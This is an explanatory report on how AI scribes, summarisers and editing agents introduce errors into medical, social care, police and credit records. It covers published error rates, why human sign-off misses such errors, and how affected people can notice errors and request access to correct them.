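# Correcting AI-Introduced Errors in Administrative Records That Affected People Cannot See

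## What administrative records are and what counts as an AI-introduced error

An administrative record is information about a person that an organisation keeps and uses to make decisions about them. Examples include hospital charts, social workers' case files, benefit claims, police reports and credit files. Such records are mostly a by-product of other business. ADR UK's *What is administrative data?*, an introduction from a British programme that opens government data to researchers, describes administrative data as information that arises when people use public services. Its examples include school exam results, NHS hospital visits and income recorded by the tax office. The definition in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015) also covers organisations outside government. The wider definition is more useful here because a credit bureau's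 mistake, like a council's, can lead to someone losing their home.

Four parties matter to any correction. The person concerned is the person the record describes. The record holder is the organisation that keeps the record and can change it (the "controller" in EU law). The source is the organisation or system that supplied an item to the record holder (the "furnisher" in US credit law). A recipient is an organisation that received a copy of the record or something derived from it. For example, when a borrower misses a loan payment, the bank (the source) reports it to a credit bureau (the record holder), which adds it to a file and sells a report to a landlord (the recipient). The borrower is the person concerned and has no part in either transfer. A hospital can have more than one role, because it writes its own notes and then becomes a source when it sends them to an insurer.

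AI systems now do much of the writing in administrative records. An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and passes the transcript to a language model, which drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. Meers, Leishman and Salter report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026) that dozens of English councils are piloting the same method in social care, where the tools summarise assessment meetings into standard templates. Fradella and White note in *AI is writing police reports* (2026) that hundreds of US police departments have Axon's Draft One, which writes a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. Other AI systems pick a diagnosis code, sort a claim into a category, or classify two files as belonging to the same person.

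### What counts as an error

An AI-introduced error is a false, missing or misattributed item that an AI system caused in a record, whether or not a person signed off on it. The definition includes signed records because clinicians are supposed to sign every note an AI scribe drafts, and officers every AI-drafted police report. If a signature made the error the clinician's or officer's instead of the AI's, the definition would exclude almost all AI errors in these records.

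A mistake in a draft is not yet an error in a record, and much of the published evidence concerns drafts. Social workers told researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, about AI notes that falsely reported suicidal ideation. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes these as mistakes that the social workers had caught. Most of the examples below were also caught, so they are a poor guide to mistakes that nobody noticed.

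A record can accurately report a false statement. A police report that a neighbour accused a man of theft is accurate if the neighbour did accuse him, even if the man stole nothing. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) discusses *Nowak*, a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation processes the data. A candidate's wrong exam answers are accurate data because the script is meant to show how much the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, a clinic note that faithfully reports a patient's mistaken belief about her medication contains no error, so long as it presents the belief as hers.

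An AI-written note can also repeat mistakes that people made. In the simulated medical visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made 20 mistakes. One commercial scribe carried 11 of them into the note, and another carried 12. Under the definition above, these remain the interpreters' errors, but a patient who reads the note cannot tell the difference and needs the same correction. If a scribe copied a false item from an earlier AI-written note, the error would count as AI-introduced because an AI system first put it into the record.

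### Kinds of error

A fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination, is an item that nothing in the source material supports. Fradella and White describe a test in which Australian police used Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life, but on the camera footage the woman had said there were no threats. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, checked a sample of the drafts that an AI scribe wrote from their own visits. One draft gave a patient a history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

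An omission is an item from the source material that should be in the record but is missing. In the same pilot, omissions were the most common kind of error. One draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, and another left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Taylor and colleagues counted as an omission anything the physician would have included without the AI. A patient might use a different standard, and omissions are harder for patients to challenge because the record contains no wrong sentence to object to.

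In a misattribution, the item is real but the record ties it to the wrong person or event. One UC Davis draft listed an anxiety medication as the patient's when the spouse was the one taking it. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors described by clinicians at another Californian hospital system. In one, a spouse's transplant status became the patient's. In another, an AI scribe picked up a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy order because a nurse had come into the room. In the best-known case, a body camera in Heber City, Utah, recorded *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI-written summary said the officer had turned into a frog, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Any reader would notice that error, but not a spouse's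 prescription, which looks like every other line in the chart.

Many records also contain fields that take a value from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis, an offence type or a benefit category. An AI system can choose the wrong code even when the narrative beside it is correct. The published cases describe similar errors but do not quite show a false code in a finished record. One UC Davis draft reported electrocardiogram results as results of an echocardiogram, a different test, and another named the wrong type of ovarian tumour. Some of the clinicians who spoke to Guo and colleagues said that their tool turned keywords mentioned in passing into standalone diagnoses, or split one condition into several. Billing depends on how specifically the note states the diagnosis, so such an error can reach an insurer who never sees the conversation behind the note.

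A match to the wrong person happens when a system links an item, or a whole file, to somebody else. Each entry may still be accurate for the person it describes. Matching software commonly compares names and dates of birth, and AI systems can get both wrong. In a test on simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* lists nine incorrect dates of birth and one incorrect name among the scribe's 46 errors. Even one wrong digit in a date of birth can send a person's later records into a stranger's file or leave that person's own history incomplete.

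The last kind, unsupported inference, is the hardest to pin down. The system starts from something real but concludes more than the material supports. One clinician told Guo and colleagues, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive." Another said that the draft presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor states aloud that tests are meant to confirm it. Häuselmann and Custers deal with inferences that are a system's main product, such as predictions of what someone will do or readings of their emotions from their face or voice. Unlike a date of birth, a prediction may not yet have a fact to check it against.

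### A false record and a wrong decision

A record can be false even if it leads to no wrong decision. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the privacy regulator in Victoria, Australia, describes a worker who used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The agency had received a report that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but the court document presented the doll as a strength of the parents, who had supplied "age-appropriate toys". A legal officer noticed signs of AI drafting about a week later. The false content did not change any decision by the agency or the court, but OVIC still found a serious breach of the duty to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate.

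That passage also flattered the parents, so a parent who read it would have had little reason to complain, even though it endangered a small child. When a record describes several people, an error in it may hurt someone other than the person who can read it.

A single false item can also affect many decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes how a police report is used. Prosecutors use it to consider charges, officers reread it before testifying months or years later, insurers use it to work out liability, and it informs police misconduct investigations and crime statistics. Fradella and White add that because nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, the report is often the main account anyone uses to resolve the case. If a man persuades a prosecutor to drop a charge based on a false item, the item remains in the report,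 and his insurer may later rely on it.

A decision can also rest on a misreading of an accurate record. Suppose a benefits officer reads an accurate note of a hospital discharge as proof that the claimant has recovered. The record contains no error to correct, so the claimant needs to appeal the decision.

### Three ways a record can go unseen

Some people do not know that the record exists, so they do not ask for it to be corrected. Häuselmann and Custers give the example of inferred data, which companies often treat as a trade secret and leave out even when a person formally asks to see all the data a company holds on them.

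Other people could see the record but have no reason to look. A patient who attended an appointment may not log in afterwards to read the note, and many people check their credit file only after a refusal. A good share of scribe errors are probably in notes that patients could read but never do.

The law bars people from seeing some records about themselves, including police intelligence and parts of some child protection files. Better notices and easier websites don't change this, so someone else has to check these records for errors.

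AI complicates all three, because a person may read a whole record without learning that an AI system wrote it. Finding out depends on provenance, meaning stored information on where an item came from, which system wrote it, who approved it and what was changed. Draft One kept little of this information when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, examined it. A judge or defence lawyer had only the officer's memory to help them tell the AI's sentences from the officer's.

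### The steps of correction

Getting an error out of a record takes six steps, and a person who fails at any of them usually leaves it in place.

1. Notice. The person concerned comes to suspect that a record exists and that something in it is wrong.
2. See. They read it, if need be through an access request, a legal demand to see what a record holder keeps about them. For some closed records there is indirect access, in which a regulator inspects the record on the person's behalf.
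3. Request. They ask the record holder to change the item. In EU and UK law this is rectification, the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or incomplete data completed.
4. Prove. They show that the item is wrong and what should stand in its place.
5. Investigate. The record holder checks, perhaps by going back to the source, and then changes the item or refuses. After a refusal the person may be able to attach a statement of disagreement, a note of their own that stays with the record.
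6. Correct the copies. The change reaches the recipients, and the old version does not come back with the next update from the source.

The legal routes for correcting records differ by country and by type of record. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act gives consumers the right to dispute items in their credit files and requires credit bureaus to investigate. Under the US Privacy Act, people can ask federal agencies to amend records about them. The US federal health privacy regulations, known as HIPAA, give patients a similar right to ask hospitals, doctors and health insurers to amend their records. Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to rectification, and the UK kept the same right in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

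Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a record or decision and have it changed if it is wrong. The word comes from debates about automated decisions, where its meaning is unsettled. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on a proposed set of AI ethics principles for Australia and found agreement that contestability exists to protect individuals, but no agreement on what it is. They treat it as broader than "recourse", which means changing one's circumstances to get a different answer from the same model. Recourse assumes that the first answer was correct, so it does not address a false record.

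Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people an explicit right to contest decisions, but only those made by solely automated means. The right will seldom apply when an AI system drafts a case note, a social worker signs it and a judge reads it, because people have made the decision. That leaves the affected person to challenge the record itself.

Some scholars want contestability to do more than help individuals. Lyons and colleagues cite work by Mulligan and Kluttz that treats it as a way to govern AI systems, because people who challenge a system's output also expose its faults. The challengers in that work are expert users who can question the system's reasoning as they work with it. The person a record describes is usually neither an expert nor a user, and may not know that the system exists. How much oversight of AI-written records challenges from such people can provide is an empirical question,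 and depends on how many errors get through each of the six steps.

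## How AI errors enter records and how often

An AI-written note goes from recording to transcript to draft to signature, and then staff or software pick codes from it for billing, reminders and statistics. Errors can enter at any of these five stages. After the transcript stage, reviewers check the note against the conversation mainly from memory.

Other AI systems summarise long files, pull data out of letters and forms, match items to people, or edit existing files, all without processing a conversation. Researchers have published much less about how often these systems make errors.

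### From speech to coded fields

AI scribes can copy mistakes that are already in the audio. In the simulated visits described above, the interpreters made 20 scripted mistakes, 10 in relaying the patient's words and 10 in relaying the clinician's. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that one scribe carried 8 of the 10 patient-side mistakes into its notes and the other carried all 10. For the clinician-side mistakes, the counts were 3 and 2. In one scene the Spanish speaker complained of an itching throat, the interpreter said it was burning, and both notes recorded a burning throat. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would also have heard "burning" and had no reason to change the note.

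Speech recognition can work less well for people with some accents, people with speech impediments and people whose first language isn't English, the researcher Oliver Bruff said in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Social workers had also told Bruff about misspelled names and notes containing the wrong people's names. In a child protection file, a wrong name could attach an allegation to the wrong relative.

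The language model then selects what to keep, rewords it and sorts it under the headings of a template. This step can add content that nobody spoke. In the false report of suicidal ideation mentioned earlier, for example, the person had "at no point" talked about suicide, according to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Researchers who see only the finished note often can't tell whether an error came from the transcript or the language model, which was a problem in the interpreter study.

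Other systems often act on a code alone, so a code for diabetes can trigger an invitation to a screening appointment without anyone rereading the note. The main studies of AI scribes checked the wording of drafts but not the codes, so the rate of wrong codes is unknown.

### Error rates in AI-drafted notes

The fullest published count comes from the UC Davis pilot, in which an AI scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 volunteer physicians in July and August 2024. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to assess ten drafts on each of two days, and received assessments of 356 drafts, about 5% of the total. The physicians marked whether each draft had an omission, a fabrication, biased wording or an "accidental inclusion", meaning something from the visit that the AI had misattributed or should have left out. They also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected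 it.

Omissions appeared in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, accidental inclusions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. About two thirds of the drafts had a perfect score. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician rated at least one error 4 or 5, meaning a potentially serious risk. One of those drafts told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, although that was not the plan. About one in five fabrications was potentially serious, compared with one in nine omissions.

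These rates are all for drafts, and the pilot did not measure how many errors remained in the notes that physicians signed. The closest evidence is the scribe vendor's editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the AI had written them. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues did not link the edits to the errors. Physicians may have left a note unedited because it had no errors, as was true of most drafts, and a heavily edited note may still contain a wrong dose.

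If the assessed drafts were typical, roughly 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error. Nobody knows how many of these errors physicians fixed, but even if they fixed nine in ten, about 40 notes with such an error would still have gone into patients' charts. Those notes would have come from one small group of doctors in two months.

The pilot may also have undercounted errors in the drafts. The physicians were early adopters who judged drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, without a recording to check them against. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the assessment form.

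A simulation at MedStar Health, an American hospital system, gave a much higher figure. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) used scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part and researchers read the patient's while one of two commercial scribes recorded them. The residents then searched the draft notes for errors. They found 127, with at least one in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Part of the gap with UC Davis is probably because the residents were there to find mistakes, while the UC Davis physicians were seeing patients. The tools and the definitions of an error also differed.

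Omissions were the most common error with both MedStar products, but they made up 83% of the errors from one and 54% from the other. The product with fewer omissions added more irrelevant or misplaced text. Staff at a hospital that changes vendors may therefore need to look for different kinds of mistakes.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to doctors and other health professionals. The provincial procurement agency sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody mentioned or a finding of "no masses". Seventeen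 missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Two recordings can't give an error rate for ordinary visits, and one hard passage could have caused errors in many systems at once. But the test conditions favored the vendors. They produced the notes on their own premises, and although they had to attest that they had not edited them, they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. A vendor could win approval even with a score of zero for accuracy, which counted for 4% of the total, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario.

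No comparable numbers exist for social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study rests on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 councils in England and Scotland. Interviews can show what kinds of error occur and how staff deal with them, but not how often errors occur. Some of the errors reached official files. One social worker told the institute about a colleague's badly proofread note on a child's file, with wrong names in it or somebody talking about their cat. Bruff explained in the CELCIS webinar that councils' own evaluations mostly measure time saved and seldom the quality of the records, so the councils don't know the error rate either.

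### Summaries, incoming letters and matching

A system that summarises a long file works from written text, so it avoids the problems of speech recognition, but it still has to leave most of the file out. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information.

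Decision-makers who used the remaining summaries spent 23 minutes less per case on the transcript, about a third less time. A sample check found that the quality of their decisions was about the same as that of colleagues without the tool. But specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the pilot could not show what happens when a faulty summary reaches a decision-maker. Only 26 people answered the user survey, and 23% of them were not fully confident in the content of the summaries that had passed.

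A summary can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) describes research in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. Councils judge need partly by words like "disabled" and "complex", so a woman whose summary leaves them out may seem to need less care than a man in the same condition.

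Systems that process incoming documents do a similar job, but their output often goes into structured fields as well as prose. The best-documented failure happened at a London GP practice using Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests a summary and codes for each incoming document to a member of staff. In 2025, a healthy patient in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received an invitation to diabetic eye screening.

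Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the invitation to an entry marked as "generated by Annie AI". The entry dated from around the time the patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it omitted the tonsillitis and described chest pain, shortness of breath and likely angina. It also listed type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City. The address reads like sample text from a template, but the cause is unclear because Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

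According to an NHS representative, a staff member spotted the mistake and started to correct the entry, but got distracted and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error. An NHS worker who spoke to Nolan disagreed, arguing that such slips are fairly inevitable when the AI's summaries are completely inaccurate. The worker's view is more convincing, because staff who handle a pile of letters every day will sometimes save the wrong version, and the harm depends on what the AI put in it. We can't tell from this case how common such summaries are, and a fabrication without a detail like "Health City" would have been harder to spot.

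Matching is the least measured of these tasks, and there appears to be no published rate for how often AI systems put an item in the wrong person's record. Matching software typically scores each pair of records on how well the names, dates of birth and other details agree, and links the pair if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software more likely to join different people's records but less likely to split one person's history in two.

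### AI agents that edit files

An AI agent can open, change and save an existing file many times without a person reading each version. Unlike a note-taking tool, it can therefore damage parts of the file that were already correct.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 language models on repeated editing in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They gave the models pairs of instructions that cancel each other out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect model would end with the original ledger, so the researchers could count any difference as damage. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the strongest models had damaged about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 models was 50%.

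Most edits were almost perfect, but a few went badly wrong. About 80% of the total loss came from rounds in which the score fell by at least ten points. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. Weaker models mainly deleted content, which a reader might notice because the file gets shorter. Stronger models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it.

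Models did worse on longer documents. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 91% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens (somewhat under 1,000 words), but only 60% on documents ten times as long. Social care and hospital files can be far longer than that. Giving the models basic tools for reading files and running code did not help.

None of the documents were case files, and most of the tasks were harder than adding a visit to a chart, because they reorganised the whole document. OpenAI's score on the full test also rose from 14.7% with a model from November 2024 to 71.5% with one from March 2026, so the 25% figure probably overstates the damage from the newest models. A record holder would still need to know how often its own agent makes one of the rare bad edits, and a short trial is a poor way to find out, because Laban and colleagues found pairs of models that did equally well after two edits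 but had very different scores after 20.

### Time saved and the errors in human notes

People made mistakes in records before AI did, so AI-written records should be compared with the ones they replace. The UC Davis and MedStar studies don't allow that comparison because neither included human-written notes of the same visits.

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) summarises a study by Reddy and colleagues that compared notes from 11 AI scribes with human notes on five standardised primary care visits. The human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, but these scores measure overall quality, not the number of false statements. Five staged visits also differ from a full day in a clinic, where a doctor may write up the morning's patients in the evening.

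Social workers' accounts suggest that notes written without AI can be poor. Parker reports that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, largely because of documentation, and concedes that a carefully used AI tool might match or beat a stretched social worker's own notes. Some interviewees felt that the tools captured things they would otherwise have forgotten, and others used the tools to clear backlogs. A note drafted on the day of a visit, even with some errors, may well be more accurate than one written from memory two weeks later.

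Some staff save a lot of time. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said in the CELCIS webinar that a pilot team had saved up to nine hours a week on administration. Before that, the council's children and families staff had been working an average of nine hours a week beyond their paid hours. Bruff's interviewees ranged from people who had halved their writing time to people who occasionally saved two or three minutes.

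An AI scribe can even correct a human error. In the interpreter study, a parent said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, but the interpreter left out the wheezing. One of the two scribes picked it up from the Spanish and put it in the note, which a clinician who didn't speak Spanish could not have done. In another scene, the interpreter told the patient to take a painkiller every four hours when the doctor had said six. Both notes had the correct interval, but the patient went home with the wrong instructions.

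The evidence shows that AI drafts of administrative records regularly contain errors, some of them serious, and that the accuracy of the final record depends heavily on whoever signs it. It doesn't settle whether AI has made these records more or less accurate overall.

### Why sign-off misses errors

Officials tend to answer concerns about accuracy by citing human review. After the Ontario audit, the responsible minister said that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). However, the Auditor General of Ontario had found that the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. In *Asylum*, the British Home Office minister Norris (2026) cited the "human in the loop" principle in reply to a parliamentary question about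 faulty asylum summaries.

Omissions are the most common errors in AI drafts and the hardest for a reviewer to catch. The doctor has to recall something that isn't on the screen, which is harder than recognising that something on it is wrong. Biro points out that this gets harder still if the doctor reviews notes after seeing several more patients. The same problem affects the research, since the UC Davis physicians could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing.

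Reviewers also lack the means to check some statements. A clinician who relied on an interpreter can't check the record for the interpreter's mistakes. An asylum decision-maker could check a summary of a 50-page interview against the transcript, but the Home Office's pilot tool didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. Some users said this was why they saved little time.

Checking takes up the time the tools are meant to save. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they checked every line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. Employers' incentives favour the quick check. Professional Social Work describes a manager who wanted to test whether AI could let staff make two home visits a day instead of one, and a social worker who said team discussions were mostly about time saved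 and seldom about quality. If a council fills the saved hours with extra visits, social workers won't have time to check every line.

Reviewers may also overrate their own checking. None of the social workers in the study believed that AI errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen them in the work of colleagues, who were presumably just as confident. A long run of good drafts probably adds to this confidence and gives reviewers little reason to read the next one more slowly, but the editing tests suggest that a severe failure can follow many clean rounds.

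A professional can read a record carefully and still not recognize some errors. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a social worker would find harder to spot than a plainly false statement. Each summary might seem reasonable by itself, and someone would have to compare many of them to see the pattern.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that scribe software require doctors to attest that they have reviewed each note. Doctors then couldn't file a note without at least claiming to have read it, and the attestation would show who was responsible. It wouldn't help a doctor remember a symptom that the draft left out. Once the note is signed, later notes and referrals may copy it, as Sorin and Klang warn, and the next clinician has no memory of the visit. The patient remembers the visit but has to learn what the note contains before noticing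 an error.

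## Noticing an error and getting to see the record

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, found an error in her medical record when she read her urologist's letter to her family doctor. ABC News in Australia reported her case on 13 August 2026, and *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retells it. Green had agreed to let an AI scribe document her first appointment with the urologist because she didn't want to seem difficult. She read the letter after surgery for kidney stones in March. According to the letter, she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken, and this could explain some earlier bleeding around her kidney.

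Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a mention of illegal drugs would affect her case. She complained, and the urologist apologised, corrected the correspondence and promised to review how her clinic used AI. The urologist couldn't establish how the mention of mushrooms had got into the letter, but thought that something had gone wrong in dictation or transcription. The AI scribe is therefore the likely cause, though this isn't proven. The urologist did not answer when ABC asked what had changed at the clinic.

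Green was lucky that she got to read a letter addressed to someone else and that the false item was so unlike her own life that she saw at once it was wrong. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told ABC that patients often discover AI mix-ups only by chance and then struggle to find where the error started.

### How people come to suspect an error

People who haven't read their record may still notice its effects. One sign is a letter that makes no sense, like the invitation to diabetic eye screening that a healthy man in London received. Another is a refusal, such as a landlord turning down a tenant who has never missed a payment. A nurse may also ask a lifelong non-smoker when he gave up, probably because she has read somewhere that he smoked. Asking her where the information came from takes little effort, though most people would assume she had made a slip.

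Patients are well placed to catch some errors. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Someone who takes the same tablet every morning will notice a different drug name on a repeat prescription.

Many errors give no such sign. If an AI-written note leaves out a patient's weight loss, the next doctor may not order a test, and the patient receives no notice that a test was missed. A false note of drug use can lead a doctor to doubt a patient's account of pain, and the patient sees only an unsympathetic doctor. Errors that are in a person's favour, or that nobody has relied on yet, also raise no suspicion.

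A record holder can't infer from a low number of complaints that its records are accurate, because complaints come mostly from people who saw an unfavourable consequence.

### Notices that the law requires

In some fields, the law requires organisations to tell people about a decision against them and the record behind it. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that refuses someone credit, insurance or a tenancy because of a consumer report must send an adverse action notice. The notice names the bureau that supplied the report and explains that the person has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute errors in it. Employers must give applicants a copy of the report before turning them down, which leaves some time to object.

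US lenders must also give the main reasons for refusing credit, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. An applicant who has never paid late but is refused for "late payments" can then tell which item is false.

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, must generally give someone specific reasons at least ten days before cutting their cover. When a US federal benefits agency finds a discrepancy by matching its files against another agency's, it usually has to verify the finding and give the person a chance to contest it before reducing or stopping payments. This requirement protects people from some false matches, but it covers only programmes that meet the legal definition of computer matching.

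If a lender rejects an applicant after checking a database, EU law requires it to tell the applicant the result of the check and name the database. The GDPR also requires organisations that obtain someone's data from elsewhere to tell that person, normally within a month, but they need to name only the categories of data and the source. A patient who learns that an insurer holds "diagnoses" from a hospital still doesn't know that one of them is wrong.

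Adverse action notices work because a bureau's report leads to an identifiable refusal. Much of the harm from case notes comes instead from small judgments that nobody announces. A hospital that gives a patient a later appointment because of a wrong code usually has no equivalent duty to tell the person affected, and neither does a social worker who closes a case after reading a faulty summary.

Patients may also not know that AI wrote the note. In a survey that Gefen cites, 40% of responding Australian family doctors regularly used AI scribes in November 2025, up from 22% in August 2024. In its guidance, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) tells clinicians to disclose that they use these tools, and suggests doing so through waiting-room posters, registration forms or the booking process. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian advocacy group, described practices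 that relied on a sign alone, which it considers insufficient under privacy law. Even a patient who reads the sign learns only that the clinic uses AI, and has no particular reason to check the note.

### Portals and what patients find in their notes

The quickest way to see medical notes is often a patient portal, a website or app that shows people parts of their own record. US rules against "information blocking" require most providers with electronic records to release notes without needless delay, so patients can often read a note soon after the clinician signs it. In England, the NHS App shows many patients new entries in their family doctor's record. Portals rarely include the recording or the AI's draft, and some leave out letters between professionals, such as the one Green read.

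Patients who can't find a document in the portal can ask for it formally. HIPAA gives US providers 30 days to respond, with one extension of up to 30 more, and lets them charge a reasonable fee for copies.

The largest survey of what patients notice predates AI scribes. In 2017, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients of three US health systems for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (2020). Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the previous year, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of that group considered it serious. This means about one reader in eleven reported a mistake they considered serious. Wrong diagnoses were the most common mistakes that patients rated very serious, followed by errors in medical history. A few patients reported notes that described somebody else.

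We can't tell from the survey how many notes contained errors. Only about 22% of the people invited took part, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. The researchers didn't check what patients reported against charts or recordings, so some of these mistakes may have been misunderstandings or disagreements with a doctor's opinion. Patients will also have missed some errors, especially in technical passages. Everyone in the survey had portal access, so we can learn little from it about people who never log in.

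Still, clinicians presumably thought these notes were fine when they signed them, and thousands of patients disagreed. Patients who had read four or more notes were about three times as likely to report a mistake as those who had read one. Some of that gap exists because more notes contain more mistakes, but the gap is still a good reason to read older notes as well as the latest.

### Credit reports and formal access requests

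Credit files are unusually easy to see. US law entitles people to a free report every year from each of the three nationwide bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and the bureaus now offer free weekly reports online. Each bureau must also tell people who obtained their reports in the past year, or in the past two years if it was for employment. Checking is worthwhile because about one in five participants in a Federal Trade Commission study had an error that a bureau later corrected. Companies that screen tenants or job applicants keep separate files, so someone whose credit report has no errors may still need to write to them.

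The GDPR's right of access, in Article 15, covers a far wider range of records and applies to companies and most public bodies. A person can make a request by emailing the record holder and asking for a copy of everything it holds about them. The record holder must reply within one month, but can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, provided it explains the delay within the first month. The first copy is free.

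A list of data fields may not be enough to reveal an AI-introduced error. A printout of the data in a case note might correctly list a parent's name, address and date of birth but leave out the paragraph containing the false statement. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of their data, including whole documents where they need those to understand the data.

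The UK kept the same right and time limits after Brexit, but a 2025 law confirms that record holders only need to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search. Such a search could leave out old drafts or recordings on a supplier's servers if they are hard to retrieve.

The US Privacy Act is much narrower. It covers federal agencies but not companies, states or cities, and only citizens and permanent residents can use it. It gives access only to records that the agency retrieves by the person's name or another identifier, so someone may be unable to see a false claim about them in an AI summary in a relative's file. The Act sets no deadline for granting access, so the timing depends on each agency's rules and backlog.

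A record holder has to check a requester's identity before it releases a file. Under the GDPR, it may ask for more proof only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. US agencies often ask for a notarised signature or a signed statement under penalty of perjury. An error in the record can cause the right person to fail the check. If an AI scribe entered the wrong date of birth, the patient may fail by giving the right one. Credit bureaus' online checks can ask about loans in the file, and when a bureau has mixed two people's files, the expected answer may be someone else's loan. People can get around this by posting identity documents, but that takes longer.

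When record holders refuse or cut down a request, they commonly say that they need to protect other people mentioned in the file, that the material is a trade secret, or that the request is excessive. Under the GDPR, they should normally black out other people's data and release the rest. Some files are exempt from access altogether. A reply that no record exists may also be wrong, because staff who search under the right name won't find an item that a system filed under the wrong one.

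### What to ask for when AI may have written the record

A general request will usually produce the final text, which may show the error but not how it got there. Someone who suspects that an AI system introduced the error should also ask for the other items by name. The table shows how Article 15 of the GDPR treats each of them.

| Item | What it can show | Does Article 15 cover it? | Common obstacle |
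|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | The error itself | Yes | Blacked-out passages about other people |
| Recording | What people actually said | Yes, while it exists | Early deletion |
| Transcript | Whether the software misheard | Yes, while it exists | Early deletion |
| First draft | Whether the error was there before human review | Probably, while it exists | The final version overwrites it |
| Edit history | What changed, and when | In part, usually without staff names | Poor logging, or a claim that logs are internal |
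| System used | Whether AI drafted the text | Not clearly | Holder replies that this isn't personal data |
| Recipients | Where copies went | Yes, by name if the holder knows them | Holder lists only broad categories |

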